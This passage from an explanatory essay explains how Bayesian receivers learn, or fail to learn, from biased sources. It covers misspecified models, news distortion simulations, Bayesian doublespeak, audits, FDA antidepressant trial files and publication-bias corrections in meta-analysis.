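Liang also presents a theorem by Robert Berk on misspecified models in general. As reports accumulate, the receiver's beliefs concentrate on the hypothesis closest to the real process. Distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log likelihood ratio per report in favour of the real process over the hypothesis. With an honest source in state A, 25 percent of the reports are "b". The receiver expects 12.5 percent if A is true and 37.5 percent if B is true, so the real figure is halfway between. But getting twice as many "b"s as expected is less likely to happen by chance than getting a third fewer. The divergence is 0.08 bits per report for A and 0.05 for B, so he settles on B even though A is true.

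Bayes' rule alone will not warn him that both hypotheses fit badly. As Liang points out, a reasoner who is certain of a model never abandons it, however much evidence builds up against it. After a thousand reports from the honest source, the receiver is certain of B, which should have produced about 375 "b"s, and he has heard only 250. That is a gap of about eight standard deviations, and he would notice it if he compared the total with his prediction. Unfortunately, this check does not catch every mistake. If B is true and the source alters 5/6 of its *b*s, then 87.5 percent of the reports are "a", which is exactly what he expects in state A. (Treating λ as unknown does not solve this problem, as the next section explains.)

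### Hyperbole in the news

A receiver may also make no correction at all. Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023), in *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*, simulated readers who treat what journalists report as a fair sample of events. Each event, such as the severity of a hurricane season, is a number drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean between 0 and 2, where 0 is what society considers normal.

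The journalists distort the record in up to three ways. Under hyperbole, they multiply every number by a factor h between 1 and 3. Under extremity bias, they report only events more than a certain distance from zero. Under fair reporting, they pair each event on one side of zero with the next event on the other side, however rare events on that side are. The readers are good Bayesians except that they trust the sample, and they use the reports to estimate the mean and variance of events. Mohseni and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with 1,000 reports per reader.

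Without distortion, readers' beliefs closely matched the truth. Under hyperbole, their beliefs nearly always matched the reports instead. If the true mean is 1 and h is 2, readers believe the mean is 2 and the variance is 4. Extremity bias can raise or lower the estimated variance. With a true mean of 1, leaving out all events within 1 of zero raises the estimated mean to about 1.66 but lowers the variance to about 0.77, because hardly any reports below the true mean remain. Fair reporting alone would lower the estimated mean to about 0.38.

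These errors in the mean all disappear if the true mean is zero. From this, Mohseni and colleagues conclude that a mistaken idea of what is normal can make reporting more misleading, because it determines what journalists see as extreme and where they draw the line between the two sides. They suggest that false beliefs could lead to distorted reports, which could then lead to more false beliefs. However, their model keeps the neutral point fixed, so the simulations do not show this feedback.

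Across all the settings, fair reporting reduced the average error in the mean, but only because it counteracted the other distortions. When the true mean is 1, doubling every number leads readers to an estimate of 2, and adding fair reporting lowers it to about 0.76. The benefit disappeared when the philosophers gave their readers confirmation bias, making them more likely to ignore a report the further it was from their current estimate. Extremity bias and fair reporting can both produce two clusters of reports, and these readers drifted towards the nearer one. Under extremity bias, two readers who started with identical beliefs could end up at opposite extremes because of the order in which the reports arrived. Hyperbole did not divide readers in this way, because it spread the reports more widely and so gave readers with very different views something to agree with.

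The exact size of these effects means little, as Mohseni and colleagues say, because it depends on the settings they chose. The readers in their model also never notice when reports look nothing like a normal distribution. Still, the comparison shows that the most dishonest practice is not necessarily the hardest to correct. Hyperbole is the only one of the three that involves false statements, but a reader who knew h could undo it completely by dividing. A reader who knew that journalists were leaving out moderate events could allow for the gap when estimating the mean, but only by relying on assumptions about the shape of the distribution, and he still wouldn't know what the missing events were.

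*A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) compares trusting and vigilant listeners in a model where speakers say only true things but select which ones to say. The trusting listeners assumed that the speaker wanted to inform them. They learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easily misled by speakers who wanted to persuade them. The vigilant listeners considered what else the speaker could have said, and they recovered the truth more accurately even when the speaker's only aim was to persuade. They also learned more slowly, as does a receiver who correctly discounts Liang's news source.

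### How one wrong belief spreads to other sources

People often judge an unfamiliar source by comparing it with one they already know. This works badly if they are wrong about the familiar source. Hu, Kovach and Li (2023), in *Learning News Bias*, study a receiver who follows several news outlets over a long time. In each period, the true state of affairs is a new number drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each outlet reports

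report = true state + the outlet's bias + random error.

The receiver has fixed and incorrect beliefs about the biases of some familiar outlets. He uses Bayes' rule to estimate the other outlets' biases from their reports.

In the long run, he misjudges every unfamiliar outlet by the same amount:

D = Σ νᵢ dᵢ / (1 + Σ νᵢ), with both sums over the familiar outlets only.

Here dᵢ is the bias he attributes to outlet i minus its real bias, and νᵢ is the outlet's precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its random error. His estimates of the true state are off by −D on average, which adds D² to his average squared error.

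Suppose positive numbers are conservative, and he has one familiar outlet with a precision of 1 and a conservative bias of 1, which he thinks is neutral. Then d is −1 and D is −1/2. The outlet's reports average 1, while he expects them to average 0. Since he is certain that the outlet is neutral, he attributes half of the difference to events and half to random error, so his picture of the world is too conservative by 1/2. A neutral new outlet's reports average 0, so he concludes that it has a liberal bias of 1/2.

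Adding neutral outlets reduces the random error in his estimates, but even with thousands of them his view of the world would still be off by 1/2, because the formula for D does not include the number of unfamiliar outlets or their accuracy.

Greater accuracy can even make him worse off. With the familiar outlet and one unfamiliar outlet, each with a precision of 1, his average squared error is 1/3 from noise plus 1/4 from the wrong belief, or 0.58. If fact-checkers raise the familiar outlet's precision to 4, the error from noise falls to 1/6, but he relies on that outlet more heavily, so D grows in magnitude to −0.8 and his average squared error rises to 0.81. Hu and colleagues conclude that fact-checking unfamiliar outlets always helps a receiver like this, while fact-checking the ones he has fixed ideas about may backfire.

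The model is one possible explanation for the hostile media effect, the tendency of people on opposite sides to see the same coverage as biased against them. A conservative who underestimates the conservative bias of his favourite outlet will see a liberal bias in new outlets, and a liberal can make the opposite mistake. In the model, wrong beliefs about familiar outlets are enough to produce this pattern. This doesn't show that they are the main cause, since the model assumes those beliefs and people may have other reasons to see hostility in the news.

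Correcting only some of a receiver's mistakes can also leave him worse off. Suppose he follows two familiar outlets, each with a precision of 1, and believes that both are neutral, when one has a conservative bias of 1 and the other an equal liberal bias. His two errors cancel, so D is 0. If he then learns the truth about only the liberal outlet, D becomes −1/3 and his picture of the world becomes too conservative. *Misspecified Model Estimation and Its Impact on Predictions* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a later and more general version of the work, raises the same concern about campaigns that correct people's views of some outlets more effectively than others. It also applies the model to a manager who wrongly believes that prejudiced senior staff rate minority workers fairly. The manager underestimates those workers, and bringing in new raters does not help, because he judges the new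 raters by the old ones.

So far, the receiver has known how noisy the outlets are. If he has to estimate that too, his mistake about the familiar outlet makes the reports fit his model badly, and he attributes the poor fit to noise. As He and colleagues show, this reduces the distortion in his beliefs about the world. In the example with one familiar outlet, he gives that outlet less weight, and the average distortion falls from 1/2 to 1/3. He still believes that the neutral outlet has a liberal bias of 1/2.

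## Why the degree of bias may be impossible to learn

A receiver who worries about assuming the wrong rate can instead treat the source's bias as a second unknown, give some probability to every possible rate, and use the reports to update his beliefs about the source and the world together. In the example of the news source, this keeps him from becoming certain of a falsehood. But however many reports he hears, he may never learn how biased the source is, and if he doesn't, he may never learn the truth either.

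### Updating on the state and the bias together

The receiver starts with a joint prior, which gives a probability to every combination of a state of the world and a rate λ. Each report then changes the weight of every combination:

new weight on (state, λ) ∝ old weight × P(report | state, λ).

To find his odds on state A, he adds the weights of all combinations that include A and divides by the total for B.

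Liang's news source again has signals that are 75 percent accurate and reports a *b* as "a" with probability λ. For a receiver who thinks the two states are equally likely and has a flat prior on λ from 0 to 1 in either state, the first "a" has an average probability of 7/8 if A is true and 5/8 if B is true. Its likelihood ratio is 1.4, the same as for a receiver who is sure that λ is 1/2.

The same report also changes his opinion of the source, by an amount that depends on the state. If A is true, most signals are *a*s anyway, so an "a" is weak evidence about λ, and his average estimate of it rises only from 0.50 to 0.52. If B is true, an "a" is more likely to be an altered *b*, and his estimate rises to 0.60. A second "a" is therefore more likely in state B than the first was, and its likelihood ratio is only 1.26. After ten "a"s in a row, his odds on A are 2.9 to 1, whereas a receiver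 sure that λ was 1/2 would have reached 29 to 1.

Reports against the source's interest also change in evidential weight. A "b" no longer divides the odds on A by exactly 3 once the receiver has different estimates of λ for the two states. After a single "a", the next "b" divides them by about 2.5.

### Where the odds stop

Suppose the reports go on forever and 80 percent of them are "a". A source would produce this share in state A if λ is 0.2 and in state B if λ is about 0.73, so both combinations fit the reports perfectly.

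| Long-run share of "a" | λ if A is true | λ if B is true | Final odds, starting from even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | impossible | 0.47 | B is certain |
| 70% | impossible | 0.60 | B is certain |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.73 | 3 to 1 for A |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.87 | 3 to 1 for A |

The 3 comes from the range of possible shares of "a" reports, which is three times as wide in state B as in state A. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the share rises from 75 to 100 percent in state A and from 25 to 100 percent in state B. With a flat prior on λ, the receiver spreads his probability evenly over 25 points if A is true and over 75 points if B is true. Any narrow band of shares above 75 percent is therefore three times as likely in state A. A share below 75 percent is possible only in state B.

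With 80 percent "a"s, his odds are about 1.6 to 1 after ten reports, 2.6 to 1 after a hundred and 3 to 1 after a thousand, where they stay. By then, he believes that λ is 0.2 if A is true and 0.73 if B is true. Either way, the next report has an 80 percent chance of being "a", so he can learn nothing more about the state from the reports, although he can predict them as well as anyone could.

If A is true, he can therefore never become more than about 75 percent sure of it. (An exactly honest source is a borderline case, where the share of "a"s hovers around 75 percent and his odds keep wandering between 0 and 3.) If B is true, he will discover it as long as λ is below 2/3. Above that, he will end up at odds of 3 to 1 for the wrong state. This is a much smaller mistake than the receiver with a fixed rate of 1/2 made earlier. That receiver reached odds of 180,000 to 1 after 100 reports, while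 the receiver with a flat prior stays just under 3 to 1 on the same reports.

A different prior on λ would give a different limit. If g(λ) is the density of his prior, the final likelihood ratio for an 80 percent record is

3 × g(0.2)/g(0.73).

Suppose two receivers both begin with even odds on the state. One expects sources to be fairly honest and uses the density 2(1 − λ), which falls steadily from λ = 0 to λ = 1. The other is a cynic and uses 2λ, which rises steadily. After unlimited reports, the first has odds of 9 to 1 on A (90 percent) and the cynic has odds of 9 to 11 (45 percent), and further reports from this source will not bring them closer.

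### What decides whether the bias can be learned

The receiver can learn the state when each long-run record he considers possible could come from only one state. Once he knows the state, he can also work out λ, the degree of bias. If he knows that λ is either 0 or 1/2, the long-run share of "a" reports is 75 or 87.5 percent in state A, and 25 or 62.5 percent in state B. These four shares are all different, so he will learn both the state and λ. If he knows instead that λ is either 0 or 2/3, he cannot tell an honest source in state A from a biased one in state B, because both report "a" 75 percent of the time.

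The receiver also has to know which way the source leans. A share below 75 percent proved B because he knew that the source favoured A. Suppose it is just as likely to favour B, in which case it turns *a*s into "b"s at an unknown rate with a flat prior. A share of 70 percent could then come from a source in state A that reports a few *a*s as "b"s. Any share between 25 and 75 percent is now equally likely in either state, so a receiver who started with even odds would still have even odds after an endless record.

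### Two people who never agree

Many models of learning avoid this problem by assuming that people know how the evidence arises. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that a Bayesian who gives the truth some probability will eventually learn it, provided the evidence is informative. Two people who see the same evidence would then eventually agree, whatever they believed at first. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that even very slight doubt about how the evidence arises can prevent this agreement.

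In a version of their example, two people watch the same endless series of *a*s and *b*s. The first is almost sure that *a* comes up 75 percent of the time in state A and 25 percent in state B. The second is almost sure that the figures are 77 and 23 percent. Each is 99 percent sure that the true share is within half a percentage point of his own figure, and spreads the other 1 percent evenly over all possible shares.

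If the share turns out to be 75 percent, the evidence multiplies the first person's odds on A by about 9,900. The second person did not expect this share in either state, so he concludes that the signals do not mean what he thought and goes back to his prior. If the share is 77 percent, the second is convinced and the first goes back to his prior. If it is 50 percent, both go back to their priors. If they began by giving A probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, they will end up at least about a third apart whatever the share is.

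Both people expect this in advance, because each is almost certain that he will learn the truth and that the other will not. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that as a person's doubts about the signals shrink, he becomes nearly certain that he will learn the truth. To expect agreement, he must also be confident that the other person will learn it, and he may not be, however small the doubts are. For every model in which people know how the signals arise, Acemoglu and colleagues can construct a version with vanishingly small doubts in which both people expect their beliefs to stay far apart.

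Not all small doubts have this effect. Suppose one person expects a share of 60 percent in state A and 40 percent in state B, and the share turns out to be 80 percent, as the other person expected in state A. The result is 20 points from the first person's figure for A and 40 from his figure for B. If his doubts follow a normal curve, which falls off very quickly, then the smaller they are, the more strongly he will favour A, and the two will end up agreeing. If the probability he gives to a miss falls only with the square of its size, the result is just four times as likely in A as in B, however small his doubts become. Starting from even odds, he ends up 80 percent sure of A, while the other person is nearly certain of it. Such slowly falling curves can arise when someone thinks the errors are normal but doesn't know how large they usually are.

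The theorem is about the very long run. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that if the doubts are small enough, two people who would agree without them will have similar beliefs for a long time before their beliefs diverge, because a short record is too imprecise to reveal the difference between their models. The theorem is therefore a weak explanation for disagreements about a modest amount of shared evidence. The example of the trusting receiver and the cynic above explains them better, since those two have large doubts about the source and disagree about its likely bias from the start.

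Liang points out that people in this position can come to make the same predictions about future signals and still disagree about the state. The receiver who puts 90 percent on A and the cynic who puts 45 percent on it both expect four in five of the next reports to be "a".

### Doublespeak

A receiver may think that exact honesty is more likely than any particular degree of bias. Suppose he gives it a probability of 1/2 and spreads the rest evenly over the possible values of λ. He can then learn about the state from the reports. If 75 percent of them are "a", this is the share an honest source would produce in state A, while a source in state B would produce it only if λ were exactly 2/3. His odds on A reach about 8 to 1 after 100 reports and 70 to 1 after 10,000.

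This reasoning assumes that a biased source is no more likely to have a λ of 2/3 than any other value, but a source that wants to be mistaken for an honest one has a strong reason to choose 2/3.

In *Bayesian Doublespeak*, Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) study sources that choose their reports with this in mind. In their main example, the source receives an endless series of signals, each 75 percent accurate, and issues a report after each one. A good source wants receivers to act on the true state, a single-minded source wants them to act as if the state were A even when it isn't, and a malevolent source wants them to act on the wrong state. Receivers don't know which type they face. Cheng and Hsiaw say a source doublespeaks if it is untruthful and its reports have the same long-run frequencies as those of another type of source in the opposite state.

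A single-minded source can produce the record a good source would produce if A were true by ignoring its signals and saying "a" at random 75 percent of the time. Cheng and Hsiaw call this a mimicking equilibrium. Receivers then hear 75 percent "a"s if A is true, whichever type of source they face, and also if B is true and the source is single-minded. If they initially gave the source a probability t of being good, this record has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − t) in favor of A. A receiver who gave the source a 50 percent chance of being good doubles his odds on A, and one who was 90 percent sure multiplies them by 10. If receivers instead hear only 25 percent "a"s, they can be certain that B is true and the source is good.

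In what Cheng and Hsiaw call a mirroring equilibrium, a malevolent source reverses every signal. A record of 75 percent "a"s could then arise either because A is true and the source is good, or because B is true and the source is malevolent. The likelihood ratio for A over B is t/(1 − t), where t is the prior probability that the source is good. Someone who was 80 percent sure that the source was good multiplies his odds on A by 4. Someone who was only 30 percent sure multiplies them by 3/7, so the same reports lower his confidence in A.

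In the mirroring case, an endless record is exactly as informative as one statement from a person who knows the answer and tells the truth with probability t. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng and Hsiaw (2022), makes the general point that the results are the same as in a game where the source knows the state and sends a single message. Many reports remove the noise in the source's signals but not the doubt about its motives.

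Cheng and Hsiaw prove that receivers learn the state for certain, whichever type they face, if and only if no type doublespeaks and no type sends pure noise. A biased source that altered half of its *b*s would not stop them, as the four distinct shares in the earlier example show. But a bad source would not choose a strategy that receivers could decode so easily. In their model, reports can reveal the state completely only if every possible type is good. If none is good, receivers ignore the reports. When the source may or may not be good, receivers listen only because it might be, and the bad type exploits their attention by doublespeaking.

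The paper applies the model to doctors who may be recommending an expensive drug because its manufacturer pays them. A doctor who believes in the drug and one who recommends it for the money give patients the same assurances. Cheng and Hsiaw cite evidence that doctors who take such payments prescribe more branded drugs, and that some of their patients still choose cheaper ones. This fits the mimicking equilibrium, but it would also fit simpler explanations in which some patients care more about price.

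Fact-checking may not stop this, because a receiver who is already confident enough won't pay for it. In the 2022 version, each receiver can pay a cost c, after hearing all the reports, to learn the true state. If a wrong decision costs him 1, he will pay only when his probability for A is between c and 1 − c, which is between 20 and 80 percent when c is 0.2. In the mimicking case, with even prior odds on the state, a receiver who gave the source an even chance of being good is now 67 percent sure of A and will check. One who was 90 percent sure that the source was good is now 91 percent sure of A and won't.

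Receivers who check learn the truth, but their checking doesn't make the source more honest. A single-minded source still gains from the trusting receivers who don't check, so it does better by mimicking than by telling the truth. The threat of checking can't keep every source truthful either. If receivers believed all the reports were reliable, none would bother to check, and a bad source could then mislead them all.

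Cheng and Hsiaw find that the option to check can even make receivers worse off on average, since some pay to confirm a decision that was already right. This happens only when receivers have the wrong priors, because a receiver whose probabilities are correct pays only when he expects the answer to be worth the cost.

Two other remedies have mixed results. When sources care what people will think of them once the truth comes out, some bad sources start telling the truth, but for others the only remaining equilibrium is one where receivers ignore the reports. A policymaker who doesn't know the source's type may prefer to allow it one report instead of an unlimited number, because a malevolent source with a mistaken signal may then tell the truth by accident.

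### Trust and rare reports

Doubts about a source should also affect how a receiver reacts to surprising reports. When he is certain of the reporting rule, only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, so making a report rarer by the same factor in every state does not change the beliefs it leads to. A report with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 in two states has the same effect as one with probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, call this property homogeneity and regard it as the distinguishing feature of complete trust.

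A September 2026 draft by Noor and Yang gives an example of why someone without complete trust should violate it. A family member will text to ask for money with probability 2/3 if they need it and 1/3 if they don't. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. Either request favours real need by 2 to 1, but the message could also come from a scammer, who always asks.

Suppose the receiver thinks, before any message arrives, that there is a 1 percent chance of a scammer. For the family member, the probability of a request is then 0.99 × 2/3 + 0.01 = 0.67 if the need is real and 0.34 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is still 1.97. For the acquaintance, the two probabilities are 0.010198 and 0.010099, and the ratio is 1.01. If the need was initially as likely to be real as not, a request from the family member lowers the receiver's confidence that the message is genuine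 only from 99 to 98 percent, while a request from the acquaintance lowers it to 1.5 percent.

Noor and Yang then ask what happens if a person gives up homogeneity but keeps the other properties of Bayesian updating. The main one is a version of Savage's sure-thing principle: if he would make the same choice under either of two reporting rules, he should make it when he doesn't know which of them applies. They prove that he must use the likelihood

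t × P(report | state, stated rule) + (1 − t) × P(report | state, alternative rule),

where t is his trust in the rule he was told about. He is still a Bayesian, but one who allows for the possibility that the report came from somewhere else. An observer who saw enough of his choices could, under a further mild condition, work out both t and the alternative he has in mind. That would reveal his opinion of the source, which may have little to do with its actual bias.

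Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Noor and Yang cite an experiment by Saeed in which participants changed their beliefs less, on average, when the signal they saw was rarer in both states, even though the likelihood ratio was the same. An alternative rule that gives no information about the state would produce this pattern.

The theorem holds t and the alternative fixed as the stated rule varies, so it does not cover a source that loses trust by claiming to be implausibly accurate. Its formula also describes the response to only one report, and sources that warrant the same response to one report can differ in ways that matter over a longer record. Suppose the news source is either honest or always says "a", with equal probability. The first "a" has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, the same as if the source were certain to alter half of its *b*s. But the first "b" proves that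 the source is honest, and from then on the receiver can take its reports at face value. To benefit from this, he has to carry his updated trust forward after each report. If he went back to a trust of 1/2 each time, he would be assuming a fixed λ of 1/2, with the dangers that involves.

### What would make the bias learnable

The receiver can learn the degree of bias if he knows something more about the source, the honest data or the world. In each case he must assume something that he cannot fully test using the reports alone.

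He may know a limit on the bias. If λ is certainly below 2/3, the share of "a" reports will be below 75 percent in state B and at least 75 percent in state A, so he will learn the state and then the rate. The limit might come from laws against fabrication or from the difficulty of altering signals. But if he is wrong about the limit, he may reach the wrong conclusion. For example, if B is true and the source alters 80 percent of its *b*s, 85 percent of the reports will be "a", and he will become certain that A is true and λ is 0.4.

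He could protect himself by treating the limit as very likely instead of certain. Suppose he spreads 99 percent of his probability evenly over rates below 2/3 and 1 percent evenly over the rest. A record with 80 percent "a"s now takes his odds on A to about 150 to 1, which is good enough for most purposes. But a record with 95 percent "a"s takes them only to 3 to 1, because it would require a rate above the limit in either state, so more favourable reports leave him less convinced. Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the same effect with inspectors looking for signs of a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest a fault in the measurements.

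Knowing what honest data look like can also help, if the reports are detailed enough for the distortion to show. The receiver already knew how often an honest news source would say "a" in each state, but the record gave him only one number, the share of "a"s, from which to work out two unknowns. Numerical reports can give him more. Suppose honest measurements follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a source's reports average 0.8. If the true mean is 0.8 and the source reports everything, the reports will also have a standard deviation of 1. If the true mean is 0 and the source suppresses every negative result, the standard deviation will be about 0.6 and none of the reports will be below zero. Similarly, a reader who knew the true variance of events could work out how much a journalist was multiplying them.

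This works only if the receiver is right about the honest distribution and the distortion changes its shape. Adding 6 points to every result moves the curve without changing its shape, so the receiver still could not separate the bias from the true mean. The source must also be unable or unwilling to fake the right shape, because a source that can say anything can imitate an honest record in every detail. Cheng and Hsiaw note that their results do not depend on reports being limited to two values.

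The remaining way to learn the degree of bias is from information outside the source, such as an audit or a replication. Suppose the receiver has heard an endless record with 80 percent "a"s, which leaves his odds on A at 3 to 1. Someone then shows him ten of the *b*s the source received and what it said about each. If it altered two of them, this favours an alteration rate of 0.2 over one of 0.73 by about 490 to 1, and his odds on A rise to nearly 1,500 to 1. He has to assume that the source did not choose which signals he saw and that it treated them like all the others.

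Other sources can help even if he doesn't know their biases either. Suppose he follows five news sources of the same kind and has an independent flat prior on the bias of each. If all five say "a" more than 75 percent of the time, each contributes a factor of 3, and his odds on A come to 243 to 1. A single source that stays below 75 percent would prove B. The number of sources matters because each one's contribution has a ceiling, however much it reports. The factors multiply only if the biases are independent. If the five share an owner who sets the same λ for all of them, their combined record is no stronger evidence than an endless record from one, and the odds stay at 3 to 1.

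## Independent checks and what they add

The endless record with 80 percent "a"s left the receiver at odds of 3 to 1 on state A. The receiver could not tell whether the source alters a fifth of its *b*s (if A is true) or about 73 percent of them (if B is true). A few checks on the source can separate the two explanations.

### What one check is worth

Suppose an auditor slips the source a signal she knows is a *b*. The source will report it truthfully with probability 0.8 under explanation A and 0.267 under the second explanation, so a truthful "b" favours A by 3 to 1. That one passed test is as strong as all the unaudited reports the source could ever issue. Five passes in a row favour A by 243 to 1, and combining them with the 3 to 1 from the record brings the odds on A to 729 to 1.

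An auditor who can't plant signals may still be able to look up which signal the source received. She would learn nothing from checking "b" reports, because this source never reports an *a* as "b". An "a" report is genuine with probability 0.94 if A is true and 0.31 if B is true, so a genuine one favours A by 3 to 1 and an altered one favours B by 11 to 1. On average, checking an "a" report yields 1.3 bits of evidence if A is true and 1.9 bits if B is true, compared with about 0.9 bits for a planted signal. The check yields more because it reveals a real signal as well as how the source treated it.

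But if the receiver thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the source can recognise planted signals and will report them all truthfully, five passes are worth only about 4 to 1 instead of 243 to 1. Even a 1 percent chance brings them down to about 30 to 1.

### The regulator's files

Drug regulation provides this kind of check on medical journals. To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials. The agency also receives each trial's plan before the trial starts, so the company can't hide a failed trial from the agency or change the main outcome afterwards. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with what doctors could read in journals.

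| The FDA's view of the trial | Looked positive in a journal | Did not look positive in a journal | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The journals reported 51 of the 74 trials, and 94 percent of those appeared positive. The FDA considered only 51 percent of all 74 positive. The average effect size, which measures the drug's advantage over a placebo in standard deviations, was 0.31 in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals. The published effect was 32 percent larger overall, and 11 to 69 percent larger for individual drugs.

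The counts also give an estimate of the reporting rule. A trial had a 37 in 38 chance of looking positive in print if the FDA considered it positive, and an 11 in 36 chance if not. A positive article therefore favoured a truly positive trial by about 3 to 1. Non-publication was much stronger evidence, favouring a negative or questionable trial by 23 to 1. But readers can use that evidence only if they know the trial took place, so public registers of trials are useful even when they contain no results.

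Without the FDA's reviews, readers could not have known that the 11 trials that looked positive in print had failed by their original standard. A register would not have exposed this. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, a later study of 105 antidepressant trials, describes how some articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one.

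Turner's group could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing antidepressant trials or editors had rejected them. In the FDA's files on schizophrenia drugs, *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* also found a gap, with an average effect of 0.47 in the published trials and 0.23 in the unpublished ones.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published as failures (47 percent, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs) and six were not published. The last two were published only in a pooled analysis, which reached statistical significance by handling dropouts differently from the original plan. In this small set of newer trials, a truly positive trial was therefore 7.5 times as likely as any other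 to be published as positive.

The average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the files, an inflation of 0.05, down from 0.10. The inflation disappeared when the analysis included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but those doses did well in trials, so companies had fewer poor results to hide. Turner and colleagues think that new rules on registering trials and reporting their results played a major part in the improvement, but point out that lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough to cause it.

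The FDA's files can reveal selection and switched outcomes. But the companies ran the trials, so a flaw in how they treated patients or measured depression could affect both the files and the journal articles.

### Correcting without the files

Most fields have no regulator with a complete set of results. Statisticians therefore try to work out what is missing from the published studies themselves. One approach, the selection model, puts the journals' reporting rule into the likelihood. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, write the probability of a published result as

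P(x | θ, published) = p(x) × P(x | θ) / P(published | θ).

Here θ is the true effect, x is a study's estimate of it, and p(x) is the probability that a study with that estimate is published.

In their running example, a journal publishes every statistically significant result and a tenth of the others. Suppose many laboratories test the same treatment, and a reader picks up one published paper, which reports an estimate two standard errors above zero. Taken at face value, the estimate favours an effect of exactly that size over no effect by 7.4 to 1. But a study has a 56 percent chance of publication if there is such an effect and only 14.5 percent if there is none. Correcting for this lowers the ratio to 1.9 to 1.

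A register would help this reader too. If he had picked the laboratory from a list before its results came out, p(x) would cancel and the published estimate would keep its full 7.4 to 1. If the laboratory's study never appeared, its absence would be evidence of about 2 to 1 against the effect.

Nobody knows p(x), so the analyst has to estimate it along with the effect. Selection models usually let the chance of publication change only at conventional thresholds, such as a p-value of 0.05. A shortage of results that miss a threshold then indicates how many were not published.

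Readers can also check how the estimates vary with study size. On a funnel plot, which shows each study's estimate against its standard error, small studies should scatter widely but evenly around the same average as large ones. If journals prefer significant results, they will favor estimates above about 0.2 from studies with a standard error of 0.1, and above about 0.6 from studies with a standard error of 0.3. The published estimates therefore tend to rise with the standard error. A regression can measure the slope and extrapolate to a standard error of zero, where selection should no longer matter. The PET-PEESE method fits a straight line if there seems to be no effect and a curve if there seems to be one.

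Trim-and-fill, an older method, removes some of the large estimates from small studies and adds imaginary small estimates until the funnel plot is symmetrical. According to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, it usually leaves some of the bias uncorrected, and it can also adjust results that weren't biased.

Andrews and Kasy show what an analyst must assume to learn the publication rule. In the simplest case, someone has repeated each published study with new participants from the same population. Without selection, a significant original with an insignificant replication should be as common as the reverse, if the two studies are the same size. If the first combination turns up 100 times and the second only 10 times, journals must be ten times as likely to publish significant results as insignificant ones. The analyst must assume that publication depended only on the original result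 and that the replications were reported whatever their results, but doesn't need to assume anything about how large the true effects are.

Without replications, the analyst needs stronger assumptions, namely that the size of the true effect is unrelated to the standard error and that publication depends only on the ratio of the estimate to its standard error. The estimates from small studies should then look like those from large studies with extra random noise, and the analyst can use any departure from this pattern to work out how publication depends on that ratio. The first assumption fails if, for example, researchers run small studies when they expect a large effect. Andrews and Kasy accept funnel-plot regressions as a test for selection under the same assumptions, but warn against treating the result as a corrected effect, because the bias from selection does not change linearly with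 the standard error.

Both methods reveal only the relative probabilities of publication, but the correction needs only their ratio. A journal that publishes all significant results and a tenth of the rest leaves the same pattern as one that publishes half of the significant results and a twentieth of the rest.

Andrews and Kasy use replications of 18 laboratory experiments in economics to estimate that insignificant results were 2.9 percent as likely to appear as significant ones. Using the original studies alone, they get 3.8 percent. After they correct for this selection, 12 of the 18 confidence intervals include zero, compared with two before. The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, but the replicators deliberately chose a significant finding from each paper, so the estimates reflect the replicators' selection as well as the journals'.

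Andrews and Kasy also caution against taking a low replication rate as proof of selective publication. If every true effect were zero, only 2.5 percent of significant results would be significant again in the same direction, even if journals published everything.

### Testing the corrections

Researchers can also use large replications to test the corrections. *Comparing Meta-Analyses and Pre-Registered Multiple Labs Replication Projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2019) matched meta-analyses in psychology, which pool the published studies on a topic, with replications in which many laboratories followed a plan fixed in advance. Selection can have little effect on such projects. In the strictest version, according to *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026), reviewers decide on publication mainly from the question and methods, before anyone has collected data.

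The final version of the comparison covers 15 topics. In 12 of them, the meta-analysis found a significantly larger effect than the replication, and on average the meta-analyses' estimates were nearly three times as large. Kvarven and colleagues tried trim-and-fill, PET-PEESE and a selection model, and concluded that none fully removed the inflation.

In *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis*, Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022) tested more methods, including their own, on the same 15 topics. Their method fits 36 models with different assumptions about the effect and the selection, and weights each one by how well it predicts the data.

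| Method | Average estimate divided by average replication result | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.59 | 0.31 |
| Andrews and Kasy (one of two versions) | 2.35 | 0.26 |
| Trim-and-fill | 2.32 | 0.26 |
| Selection model used by Kvarven and colleagues | 2.19 | 0.25 |
| PET-PEESE | 1.31 | 0.26 |
| Robust Bayesian meta-analysis | 1.16 | 0.16 |

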